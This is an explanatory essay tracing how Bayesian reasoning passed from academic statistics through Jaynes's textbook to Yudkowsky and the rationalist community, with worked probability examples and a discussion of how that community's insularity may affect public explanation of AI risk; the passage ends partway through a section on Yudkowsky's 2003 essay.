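# How Bayesian Reasoning Passed from Academic Statistics to the Rationalist Community, and How It Shapes the Way AI Safety Is Explained to the Public

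## Bayes' theorem, degrees of belief and the people in this history

Bayesian reasoning is a method of drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence. A person who uses it gives each claim a probability that represents how strongly they believe it, and revises that probability as evidence comes in. The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, after his death. Until the mid-twentieth century, statisticians mostly called it "inverse probability", and debate over its merits was largely confined to them and a few philosophers.

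In the 2000s, Bayesian reasoning gained a new audience. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who admired the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, wrote about the subject online and founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. The rationalist community grew up there and was among the first to treat a catastrophe caused by AI as a subject for research. Its members speak of "priors" and "updating" in ordinary conversation, and some of that vocabulary has since spread to newspapers and parliaments.

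### The theorem and a worked example

Nobody disputes the theorem itself. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis, and P(H | E) is its probability given that the evidence is true. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, its probability after the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true. A probability that describes a person's degree of belief is usually called a *credence*, and *updating* means changing a credence in response to evidence.

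Bayes' theorem follows in a line or two from the definition of conditional probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), it is "a mathematical triviality" but very useful, because people who disagree about how likely a hypothesis is can often agree about how well it predicts a given result.

The standard teaching example concerns breast screening. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) adapts it from a problem Eddy published in 1982, and Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* opens with a version of it. Among women of forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test gives a positive result for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The problem is to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

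It is easiest to count women. Out of 10,000, 100 have cancer and 9,900 do not, and the test divides them like this:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with positive results, 80 have cancer, which is 7.8%. A positive result raises the probability of cancer nearly eightfold from the prior of 1%, but the woman is still much more likely to be healthy than ill. A negative result would have lowered the probability to about 0.2%.

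Most people guess far too high. Eddy reported that 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. They seem to have confused the share of cancer patients who test positive with the share of positive testers who have cancer, and so overlooked the 950 false alarms. The wording of the problem makes a large difference. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later found that 8% of physicians came close to the right answer when given probabilities, and 46% when given counts of patients. Anyone who explains a danger to the public in percentages can expect similar misunderstandings.

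A different arrangement of the theorem is often quicker to use. It works with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In the screening case it is 80% divided by 9.6%, or about 8.33. Multiplying the prior odds of cancer, 1 to 99, by this ratio gives posterior odds of 8.33 to 99, which is a probability of 7.8%, as before.

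The odds form makes it easy to see how strong a piece of evidence is. *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, a primer on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, compares a test that detects 90% of cases and gives false alarms for 30% of healthy people with one that detects 60% and gives false alarms for 20%. A positive result is equally strong evidence from either test, because both ratios are 3 to 1. If a test came up positive for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, the ratio would be 1, and as Yudkowsky points out, the result would be no more informative than a coin toss.

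Bayes' theorem also shows how two careful people can reach very different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose both accept the likelihood ratio of 8.33, but one starts from a prior of 1% and the other from 50%. The first arrives at 7.8% and the second at 89%. In medicine, they could settle on a prior by looking up how common the disease is. An unprecedented event has no base rate to look up, so a dispute about the conclusion may be a dispute about the prior.

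### Frequencies and degrees of belief

People have long argued about what a probability is. *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?* (Fienberg, 2006) cites the historian Lorraine Daston's finding that between 1837 and 1843 at least six writers, apparently working independently, distinguished the probabilities of things from the probabilities of our beliefs about things.

*Frequentism* is the view that probability is a long-run frequency. On this view, "the probability of heads is one half" describes what happens over many tosses. The 1% in the screening example is also a frequency, since somebody counted cases. Frequentism has difficulty with single events, such as a particular election or war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, where the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin.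 The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this limitation and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us".

A further problem is which cases to count. A man's chance of living to eighty depends on whether one counts him among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and one cannot tell from frequencies alone which group is right. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face a version of this problem too, when they look for a comparison on which to base a prior.

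The Bayesian alternative treats probability as a person's credence, which can be defined through betting. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 30% would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 30 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. The laws of probability then work as rules of consistency. Someone with a credence of 60% in rain and also 60% in no rain would pay £1.20 for two tickets, one on each outcome, and lose 20 pence whatever the weather, because only one ticket can pay out. The philosopher Frank Ramsey used similar arguments in the 1920s to present probability as a logic of partial belief.

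A person can hold a credence about anything they are unsure of, including events that happen only once or have never happened. A Bayesian can therefore put the probability of an AI catastrophe at, say, 5% or 50%. A strict frequentist cannot assign a probability, because there is no series of earlier civilisations that built very capable machines, and so no frequency to calculate.

Consistency is a weak requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a person could satisfy the orthodox Bayesian rules while holding beliefs that most of us would call crazy. An outside check is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, there is some reason to trust the forecaster's numbers. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known results. If someone gave human extinction a 10% chance and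 it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast, and if it didn't happen, that single outcome would be little evidence of whether 10% had been a reasonable figure.

A listener used to accident statistics may hear "a 10% chance of catastrophe" as a measurement when the speaker meant to report a state of mind, since both are expressed as percentages. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an explainer from a reference site with roots in the rationalist community, explains the Bayesian position with a coin that has landed but is still covered. A 50% credence in heads is "a fact about me, not a fact about the coin". Credences can still rest on good data, and a sensible person uses frequencies where they exist.

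### Three overlapping communities

The *rationalist community* formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias (begun in 2006), LessWrong and, from 2013, Slate Star Codex. It has no particular connection with the rationalist philosophers of the seventeenth century. Members try to hold accurate beliefs and act effectively on them, drawing on probability theory and psychologists' work on cognitive bias. Much of the community's life is online, but it has a strong base in the San Francisco Bay Area, where some members share houses and work for the same small organisations. In a 2023 survey of 558 LessWrong users, three quarters were cisgender men, most were between 25 and 35, and technical occupations were the most common.

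*Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The name dates from 2011, and its best-known thinkers are the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its supporters give money to global health, animal welfare and work on *existential risk*, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A supporter may care mostly about malaria and never have read LessWrong. The movement matters to this history mostly because it is one of the main funders of AI safety.

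The *AI safety community* consists of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the community's origins to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both wrote about AI as an existential risk. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from finding loopholes in the goal its designers set. The field remains small, with the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers by a 2025 estimate, up from about 400 in 2022. Nearly half of them work in policy and other non-technical roles.

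These groups share members, money and meeting places. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, about 22% identified as effective altruists. Among effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 that figure had fallen to about 8%.

Many people in AI safety belong to neither movement. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) finds older roots for the field in safety engineering and the ethics of technology, and describes how it has widened to include technical governance and the study of whole systems, partly in response to critics who found it too uniform. It is harder to say how many outsiders there are. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the technology company AE Studio treated effective altruists and alignment researchers (people who try to make AI systems behave as humans intend) as separate populations, while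 acknowledging that they overlap. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers roughly 125 alignment researchers, who worked at places including OpenAI, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. Most were under thirty, men heavily outnumbered women, and only four called themselves conservative. However, the company found almost all of them by posting on LessWrong, so the sample probably leaves out the people who have least to do with the rationalists.

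Insiders also disagree about what to do. In a LessWrong post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes the community as splitting into people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, and safely, and people who want nobody to race for it.

### Two claims to test

One claim about this history is that habits of thought passed from Bayesian statistics to the rationalists, and from them to AI safety. These habits include assigning a probability to a one-off event, asking what evidence would change one's mind, and treating a refusal to give a probability as evasive. Parts of this path are well documented because the people involved said what they had read. But resemblance alone is weak evidence, since Fienberg notes that Bayesian methods are now common in computer science, economics and medicine, and an AI researcher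 could easily have learned them in a university course. The claim needs evidence of borrowing, and it should also allow for what the borrowers dropped or changed.

The other claim, called the *communication bottleneck* here, is that the community's small size and oddity restrict what the public hears. Public explanation of AI risk depends on a few people who share assumptions, vocabulary and a reputation. Their explanations are harder to understand when they use terms outsiders don't know, and if they all overlook the same problem, there may be nobody around them to point it out. A scandal or strange belief among some members can also damage the credibility of the rest.

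*Whose Safety?* (2026), an academic critique, describes AI safety as a "dynamic, yet insular" community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources. The paper also repeats the argument of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that the field's intellectual ancestry goes back to eugenics, a charge that could damage the field's reputation whether or not it bears on the technical arguments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close networks and shared jargon helped a small group gain influence over policy, but they also saw a risk of intellectual monoculture in these features. The community's insularity also makes it hard to reach the public.

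The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about existential risk, and a dispute over the survey shows how the bottleneck might work. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected effective altruist funding had influenced how the questions were framed. This suspicion doesn't show that the funding changed any answers, but it does show that readers can find a result less convincing because of who paid for it.

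The bottleneck is still a hypothesis, and warnings about AI might fail to persuade people for other reasons. The event they describe has no precedent, the arguments are long, and people may find them unconvincing whoever makes them. Poor reception is consistent with all of these explanations. Better evidence would come from cases where the message stays much the same while the messenger or the wording changes.

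## How Jaynes's textbook carried Bayesian statistics to readers online

Bayes's 1763 essay, which Richard Price submitted for publication, dealt with a narrow problem. Bayes wanted to find how likely it is that an event's true probability lies between two chosen values, given how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. He began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace, unaware of the essay, solved the same problem more clearly in 1774, and Fienberg judges that Laplace's version had far more influence. One product of this work is the rule of succession, which gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that an event will happen in the next trial if it has happened in s of n trials so far. After ten successes in ten trials, that is 11/12, or about 92%.

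Later writers called the method "inverse probability" because its users reasoned backwards from effects to causes. Nineteenth-century critics such as George Boole and John Venn objected to its assumption that all values are equally likely at the start. Statisticians kept using the method, largely because nobody had offered a workable replacement.

In his 1925 handbook, *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Ronald Fisher taught scientists to use tests of significance. A researcher assumes, for example, that a treatment has no effect, then calculates how often data at least as extreme as the actual results would occur if that were true. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then developed a fuller theory of hypothesis tests, along with confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses. None of these methods requires a prior.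 Fisher quarrelled bitterly with Neyman and Pearson, but by 1950 a mixture of their ideas dominated statistics.

Fisher did not object to Bayes' theorem when the prior had a solid basis, such as a known frequency, but he thought scientists comparing theories seldom had such a basis. *Bayesian issues in the 1950s* (Stigler, 2024) quotes a similar complaint from William Feller's 1950 textbook, that "metaphysical applications" had somewhat discredited Bayes' rule.

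### The revival of the 1950s

A few people had continued to work on the older approach. The Cambridge scientist Harold Jeffreys published a Bayesian *Theory of Probability* in 1939. He lectured so badly that only about six people stayed through his course after the war. In Italy, Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that probabilities are personal. He showed that someone who thinks the order of a long series of coin tosses is irrelevant will reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias.

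The codebreaker Alan Turing used Bayesian methods in secret during the Second World War. Because clues arrived piecemeal, he worked with the odds form of Bayes' theorem and took logarithms, so that he could add the "weight" of each clue instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. When his statistical assistant, I. J. Good, asked whether this was really Bayes' theorem, Turing said he supposed so.

Good published a book on weighing evidence in 1950. Four years later Leonard Jimmie Savage, at the University of Chicago, published *The Foundations of Statistics*, which derived personal probabilities from axioms about consistent choice. Stigler describes Savage as a lonely voice for much of the 1950s. Dennis Lindley visited Chicago in 1954–55 and later built a strongly Bayesian department at University College London.

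Fienberg traces the adjective "Bayesian" in print to Fisher, an opponent of the movement, who used it dismissively in 1950. Savage's 1954 book does not contain the word. Good used it in a 1956 review, and within a few years both sides had adopted it. "Frequentist" became common only later, as the Bayesians' word for other statisticians' methods.

Savage also had to explain that a credence can have more or less evidence behind it. In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper described what he took to be a paradox: a Bayesian who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of one half, and still does after a million evenly divided tosses, so the evidence seems to have made no difference. Savage pointed out in a letter that the evidence does change the probability that the next two tosses will both be heads. After the million tosses, a person should put it at a quarter. Without them, a person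 who treats every possible bias as equally likely should put it at a third, because a first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads. Popper reprinted his argument unchanged. Someone who hears only "50%" cannot tell how much evidence the speaker has.

Good, a leading Bayesian, also wrote about the risks of AI some forty years before the rationalist blogs began. In a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. His argument does not depend on Bayes' theorem.

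### Jaynes and the reasoning robot

Edwin T. Jaynes (1922–1998) came to probability from physics, which he taught at Washington University in St. Louis. He had read Jeffreys, then R. T. Cox's 1946 paper and George Pólya's books on how mathematicians make good guesses. His 1956 Stanford lectures grew over four decades into *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which was unfinished when he died.

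In the first example in Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (1995), a policeman on a dark street hears a burglar alarm and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. He decides at once that the man is dishonest. This doesn't follow by strict logic, because the man might own the shop and have been walking home from a masquerade party when a passing truck threw a stone through his window. But the conclusion is reasonable, and it rests on experience. If policemen saw this several times a night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon learn to ignore it.

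Jaynes wanted exact rules for this kind of reasoning, and called the result "extended logic". In ordinary logic, if rain requires clouds and it is raining, then there must be clouds. Seeing clouds doesn't prove that rain is coming, but it does make rain more plausible, and Jaynes wanted to calculate how much more. To avoid arguments about human psychology, he imagined designing a robot and asked what its designers should require of it. He settled on three requirements:

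- The robot represents the plausibility of any claim by a real number.
- Its reasoning agrees with common sense about direction. For example, if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then "A and B" cannot become less plausible.
- It reasons consistently. Different routes to an answer give the same result, the robot uses all the relevant evidence it has, and it assigns equal plausibilities when its states of knowledge are equivalent.

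These demands look modest, but according to Jaynes's version of Cox's theorem, only the ordinary rules of probability satisfy them.

The argument begins with two claims, A and B, and some background information C. To judge whether A and B are both true, the robot can first judge B and then judge A assuming B is true. The plausibility that both are true should therefore be some function F of those two plausibilities. It cannot depend only on the separate plausibilities of A and B. Jaynes notes that a stranger may quite plausibly have a blue left eye and quite plausibly a brown right eye, but is very unlikely to have both.

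With three claims, the robot can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. Consistency requires the same answer:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is also continuous and increases with each of its inputs, it must be multiplication in disguise. That is, the designers can relabel the robot's scale of plausibility so that the rule becomes:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

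A similar argument shows that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. Bayes' theorem follows from the product rule. Swapping A and B in the rule gives a second expression for the same quantity, and setting the two expressions equal and dividing gives the theorem.

Cox's argument for the rules of probability does not depend on bets, unlike Ramsey's. If it works, the rules apply to any claim that is either true or false. In his 1990 paper *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes gave the name "mind projection fallacy" to the mistake of treating one's own uncertainty as a property of the outside world.

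The theory also helps explain why people disagree. Jaynes points out that a person can tell the truth and be disbelieved by listeners who are reasoning consistently, and that the same information can drive two people further apart. Suppose a scientist announces that a common drug is dangerous, and two listeners each start with a credence of 50% that it is. One thinks the scientist would be nine times as likely to say so if it were true, and moves to 90%. The other thinks the scientist is an attention-seeker who mostly raises false alarms and is twice as likely to make such a claim when it is untrue, and moves down to 33%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly. A speaker's reputation affects the likelihood ratio, so a warning from a distrusted group can be weak evidence of the danger to its audience, or even evidence against it.

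### A free draft on the web

Drafts of Jaynes's textbook were available online years before it was printed. An early web copy of Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (1994) is labeled "Fragmentary Edition of June 1994". A later version, Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (1996), could be downloaded chapter by chapter from a page that his former student Larry Bretthorst dated July 1998, less than three months after Jaynes's death. The stated aim of the archive at Washington University in St. Louis was to promote Jaynes's view of probability by distributing books and articles. Cambridge University Press published the edited text as Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003), and according to the Schneider Lab website, the book then went offline for copyright reasons. Older copies continued to circulate.

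According to American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004), the online manuscript "achieved cult status" and found many readers. It suited people outside statistics departments because Jaynes assumed a good grounding in applied mathematics but no previous study of statistics. He remarked that beginners would have less to unlearn. A physicist or programmer could read it from the beginning without taking a course or visiting a library. The book is also opinionated and often funny, and Jaynes writes as if the reader is about to escape a century of muddled thinking.

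There is little evidence of how many people read the draft, but some of its readers are known. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern cited the web version in an academic paper. In a LessWrong thread, *Draft of Edwin Jaynes' "Probability Theory"*, a reader recalls printing the draft and going through it several times before buying the hardback. LessWrong users also ran a reading group on the book. In its discussion *Compare Jaynes' framing of probability theory*, one contributor warned newcomers not to mistake Jaynes's robot for a practical design for artificial intelligence. The most important reader for this history was Yudkowsky, who took from Jaynes the idea that probability theory sets a standard for all reasoning.

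### Objections to Cox's theorem

Jaynes described the rules of probability as the only consistent rules for inference of any kind. If he was right, anyone who reasons differently is making a mistake, whatever the subject. But the theorem's conclusion is only as well supported as its assumptions, some of which are easy to overlook.

In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, first published in a journal in 1999, Halpern (2011) constructs a system of beliefs with only twelve possible outcomes that satisfies the stated requirements but does not follow the rules of probability. Three of the outcomes carry weights of 3, 2 and 14, so by the product rule the first should have a share of 3/5 × 5/19, or 3/19, among the three. Halpern's system gives it very slightly less, which breaks the rule, yet no two routes through the twelve outcomes lead to conflicting answers. Cox's proof needs his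 equation to hold for every combination of numbers, but with so few outcomes most combinations never come up. Halpern found the same unexamined step in Jaynes's version of the proof.

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern acknowledges that Cox stated the missing assumption in 1946, and gives several ways to repair the theorem. One is to add irrelevant events to the small world, such as tosses of a fair coin, until there are enough combinations. Another is to require the robot to use the same rules in every possible problem, which fits Jaynes's idea of a general-purpose reasoner. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) gives statisticians another proof and notes that the theorem is not widely known. Halpern considers the extra assumptions strong and not obviously natural, though a Bayesian who wants one set of rules for every problem may find them acceptable.

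The requirement that plausibility be a real number matters more for everyday reasoning. It means that a person can always say which of two claims is more plausible, or that they are equally plausible. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in his 1921 treatise on probability, allowed that some degrees of belief might not be measurable. Someone may have no definite opinion on whether a war in 2090 is more likely than a cure for baldness by 2040. Jaynes replied that attempts to build a theory on looser comparisons had led to the same result. He also claimed less than some of his admirers do. He did not assert that human beliefs have exact numerical values, and he told readers who disliked the robot to design another.

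### Where the prior comes from

Even people who accept Cox's theorem still need to choose starting probabilities. Bayes and Laplace began by treating all values as equally likely, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the problem is described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and nothing else is known. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube has a side shorter than 1 centimetre is one half. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, that chance is one eighth.

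Jaynes held that two robots with the same information should have the same prior, and he worked on methods for finding it. The best known is the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that leaves the most uncertainty among all those that fit what is known. If all we know about a die is that its average roll is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, this method gives a six a probability of about 35% and a one about 5%. For the cubes, Jaynes would look for a prior that stays the same when the problem is restated in equivalent terms. These methods work well when a problem has a clear structure. Fienberg calls a prior that expresses pure ignorance the "statistical holy grail" and notes that each new proposal has led to papers pointing out its inconsistencies.

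Bayesians usually reply that evidence eventually overwhelms the prior. Savage agreed but warned that this could be slow. He was firmly convinced that extrasensory perception does not exist, and said that it would take a tremendous amount of data to change his mind. Bayesians add that frequentists also make assumptions, and that it is better to state a prior openly so that others can dispute it. Both replies are persuasive when data are plentiful, but they help less with an unprecedented event.

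People who quote Jaynes often leave out a limit he set on Bayesian methods. He wrote that a problem must first pass beyond an "exploratory phase" and acquire a definite set of hypotheses, a model and priors. He thought some scientific problems never get that far. When information is extremely vague, it may be hard even to list the possibilities. Many questions about the long-term effects of a new technology are probably still in the exploratory phase.

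### When all the hypotheses are wrong

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi raised a different objection in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). Bayes' theorem redistributes credence among the hypotheses a person has listed. If they are all false, credence will still concentrate on whichever fits best, and the calculation won't show that anything is wrong. Gelman is himself a prominent user of Bayesian methods. He and Shalizi recommend treating a model, including its prior, as a provisional guess. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate new data, checks how the real data differ from the simulations, and changes the model if the differences are serious.

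Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and then tails ten times. Someone who assumes the tosses are independent and calculates the coin's bias will conclude that it is probably close to fair. But the chance that a fair coin tossed twenty times would switch between heads and tails no more than once is only about 1 in 26,000. The mistake is the assumption of independence, and updating the estimate of the bias will not reveal it.

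Stricter Bayesians answer that a model can be wrong only in comparison with some alternative, which the statistician should include in the calculation with its own prior. This works only for alternatives that somebody has thought of. Jaynes agreed with Gelman and Shalizi more than one might expect. He wrote that no amount of new data can correct a false premise in a model that nobody questions, and he believed that scientists learn most when their predictions fail. But his robot receives its hypotheses from its designers and cannot detect when they have left one out.

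### Severe tests and the decision to stop

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data that fit a claim are good evidence for it only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. How the researcher obtained the result therefore matters. Someone who tries twenty analyses and reports the best one has not tested the claim much, even if the reported figures look impressive.

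The dispute is sharpest over when to stop an experiment. Jaynes describes two medical researchers who each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned to treat exactly 100 patients, while the other had planned to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. A frequentist may draw different conclusions from the two experiments, because the researchers could have obtained different sets of results. Jaynes thought it absurd that a researcher's private intentions should affect the verdict on the treatment when the patients' outcomes were the same. In Bayes' theorem the stopping rule makes no difference here, because it multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor whatever the true cure rate is.

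Mayo's side has a good reason to care about stopping rules. If a treatment does nothing, and an experimenter runs a 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches of patients and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

Jaynes borrowed his answer from Savage, who had argued that an honest experimenter is very unlikely to reach a badly wrong conclusion just by choosing when to stop. This is because, if a hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever favouring a particular rival by 20 to 1, however long the experiment runs. But the protection depends on the prior. With a uniform prior over an unlimited range, an experimenter who keeps collecting data will eventually get a 95% Bayesian interval that excludes the true value. Bayesians can also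 correct for selective reporting by asking how likely they were to see the result given that selection, but only if they know the selection occurred.

### What statisticians do now

Few statisticians still treat the choice between the Bayesian and frequentist schools as a matter of faith. From the late 1980s, computer simulation let statisticians do Bayesian calculations that had been far too laborious, and Bayesian analysis spread through the sciences. In 2004, American Scientist remarked that younger students did not realise there had been an issue. Many researchers now choose methods to suit the problem and combine ideas from both schools.

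The 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine combined Bayesian and frequentist methods. As Polack and colleagues reported that year, the statisticians set a prior for the vaccine's effectiveness and, at the final analysis, required a posterior probability above 98.6% that the vaccine was more than 30% effective. As a frequentist safeguard, they chose their thresholds so that a vaccine that was no more than 30% effective would pass at most 2.5% of the time.

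A reader who knew only Jaynes would struggle to see why the safeguard was necessary. Jaynes called performance over many repetitions a "lesser problem" that a Bayesian did not need to discuss, since the best method for each individual case must also be best in the long run. That is true if the model and prior are sound, but statisticians are not sure of either, which is partly why they simulate repeated experiments. For the same reason, they rerun an analysis with several reasonable priors and report how much the answer changes, whereas Jaynes encouraged readers to look for the one prior that their information justified.

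Jaynes's confidence was sometimes misplaced. The reviewer of *Probability Theory* in Physics Today disputed only a handful of assertions in more than 600 pages, but advised readers not to accept all of the book's claims uncritically. In 1990 Jaynes predicted that artificial intelligence would "continue to stumble about" until its researchers returned to Bayesian probability. Bayesian methods became important in the field during the following decade. But today's leading language models learn by adjusting billions of numerical weights to predict text, and their developers do not normally give those weights a prior or calculate a posterior for them.

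## How Yudkowsky's essays turned a theorem into a standard for belief

While most statisticians were learning to combine Bayesian and frequentist methods, Yudkowsky adopted Jaynes's stricter view and applied it to every kind of belief. He had been writing for several years about machines more intelligent than people, and that interest led him to probability.

### The mailing lists

In the 1990s Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose subscribers hoped that technology would free humans from ageing, death and other natural limits. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to November 1996. Subscribers used "Singularity" to mean the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, and they expected the future to become very hard to predict after that.

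Yudkowsky believed that most people could not think clearly about technologies too far beyond what they knew. In February 2000 a separate mailing list called SL4, or "Shock Level Four", opened for the most startling ideas. A former participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the biggest topic was artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Subscribers argued about whether such a machine would be safe by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous, and the participant eventually agreed, though some others never did. In July 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

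He was still treating Bayes' theorem as a handy technique at this time, so his fear of AI probably did not come from Jaynes.

### Reading Jaynes

Yudkowsky described his conversion in *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, an October 2008 essay that begins with a puzzle. A mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys?

Of 100 mathematicians with two children each, about 25 have two boys, 25 have two girls and 50 have one of each. If somebody asks them all whether they have at least one boy, 75 say yes, and 25 of those have two boys, so the probability of two boys is one third. But in Yudkowsky's version, the mathematician volunteers that at least one child is a boy. A mathematician with one of each could just as easily have said that at least one was a girl, so only about 25 of those 50 would mention a boy. With the 25 who have two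 boys, that makes 50 who mention a boy, so the probability of two boys is one half.

Someone told Yudkowsky that one half was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians said one third because they would not guess what the mathematician might say. He was amazed that non-Bayesian statistics existed. But frequentism doesn't require the answer of one third. The calculation that gives one half uses only counts, and a frequentist who knew how mothers choose their words would accept it.

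Yudkowsky then discovered psychologists' research on cognitive bias through lecture slides on the web. The results surprised him so much that he emailed the slides' author to ask whether the experiments were real. In 2002 or 2003 an acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, bought him the collection *Judgment under Uncertainty*, partly out of annoyance that Yudkowsky read only what was online. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who led this research, treated the answer given by Bayes' theorem as correct and studied how people's judgments departed from it.

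Jaynes's textbook persuaded Yudkowsky that probability theory was a set of laws, "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". Jaynes would solve a problem by several legitimate methods, get the same answer each time, and then find the faulty step in someone else's solution. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the plans he had heard for making AI safe. People would propose a design and say they didn't see why it would fail, which he thought showed only their ignorance. He discarded his earlier theories and resolved to trust a design only if he understood it deeply enough to see that no other design would work.

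Yudkowsky already thought that advanced AI was dangerous, and Jaynes's work on probability theory led him to expect its designers to show that it was safe. But Jaynes could derive his rules from a few stated requirements, and nobody had a similar list for a safe AI, so Yudkowsky's standard was more useful for rejecting designs than for producing one.

In the essay, a memoir, Yudkowsky warns that his memory is poor. He could not recall whether he read Jaynes before or after he recognised his own mistakes. Messages to the Extropians list confirm that he was promoting Bayesian ideas by 2003. That March, subscribers discussed a problem in which 40% of eggs are blue and 25% are both blue and contain a pearl, so five eighths of the blue eggs have pearls. One man said he had got the answer without doing anything Bayesian. Yudkowsky replied that the man's division was a form of Bayes' theorem. In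 another discussion, Yudkowsky directed a subscriber to Jaynes's online lectures, which he considered more accessible than the book. A subscriber named Lee also shared a review there in which the reviewer warned of Jaynes's "many flaws" but called his message important.

### Hope, wet grass and flying saucers

Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, also from 2003, mostly teaches the arithmetic of the breast-screening problem, but near the end he turns to beliefs that people do not usually calculate. He recalls asking people in an online chat channel whether they expected a nuclear war within twenty years. One man said no, but predicted that biological warfare would kill 99.4% of humanity within ten years, and told Yudkowsky he had not said 100% because he was an optimist.

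Yudkowsky answered with a likelihood ratio. The man would be about equally likely to be an optimist whether or not a plague was going to kill everyone, so his optimism was no evidence either way. The same reasoning applies to pessimism. A woman with a positive screening result should raise her estimate of the chance that she has cancer from 1% to 7.8%, whether she is an optimist or a pessimist.

He also gives the example of wet grass. Rain nearly always wets a lawn, but so do sprinklers and dew. Suppose it rains on 20 nights out of 100, and the lawn is wet after 19 of them. It is also wet after 32 of the 80 dry nights, which makes 51 wet lawns in all. Someone who wakes to a wet lawn should put the probability of rain at 19 out of 51, or 37%. This is higher than the original 20%, but rain is still less likely than not.

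If the road is wet too, the case for rain is much stronger, because sprinklers rarely reach it. Suppose the road is wet after 90% of rainy nights and 5% of dry ones, whether or not the lawn is wet. The likelihood ratio is 18, mainly because the road is so rarely wet without rain, and the probability of rain rises to 91%.

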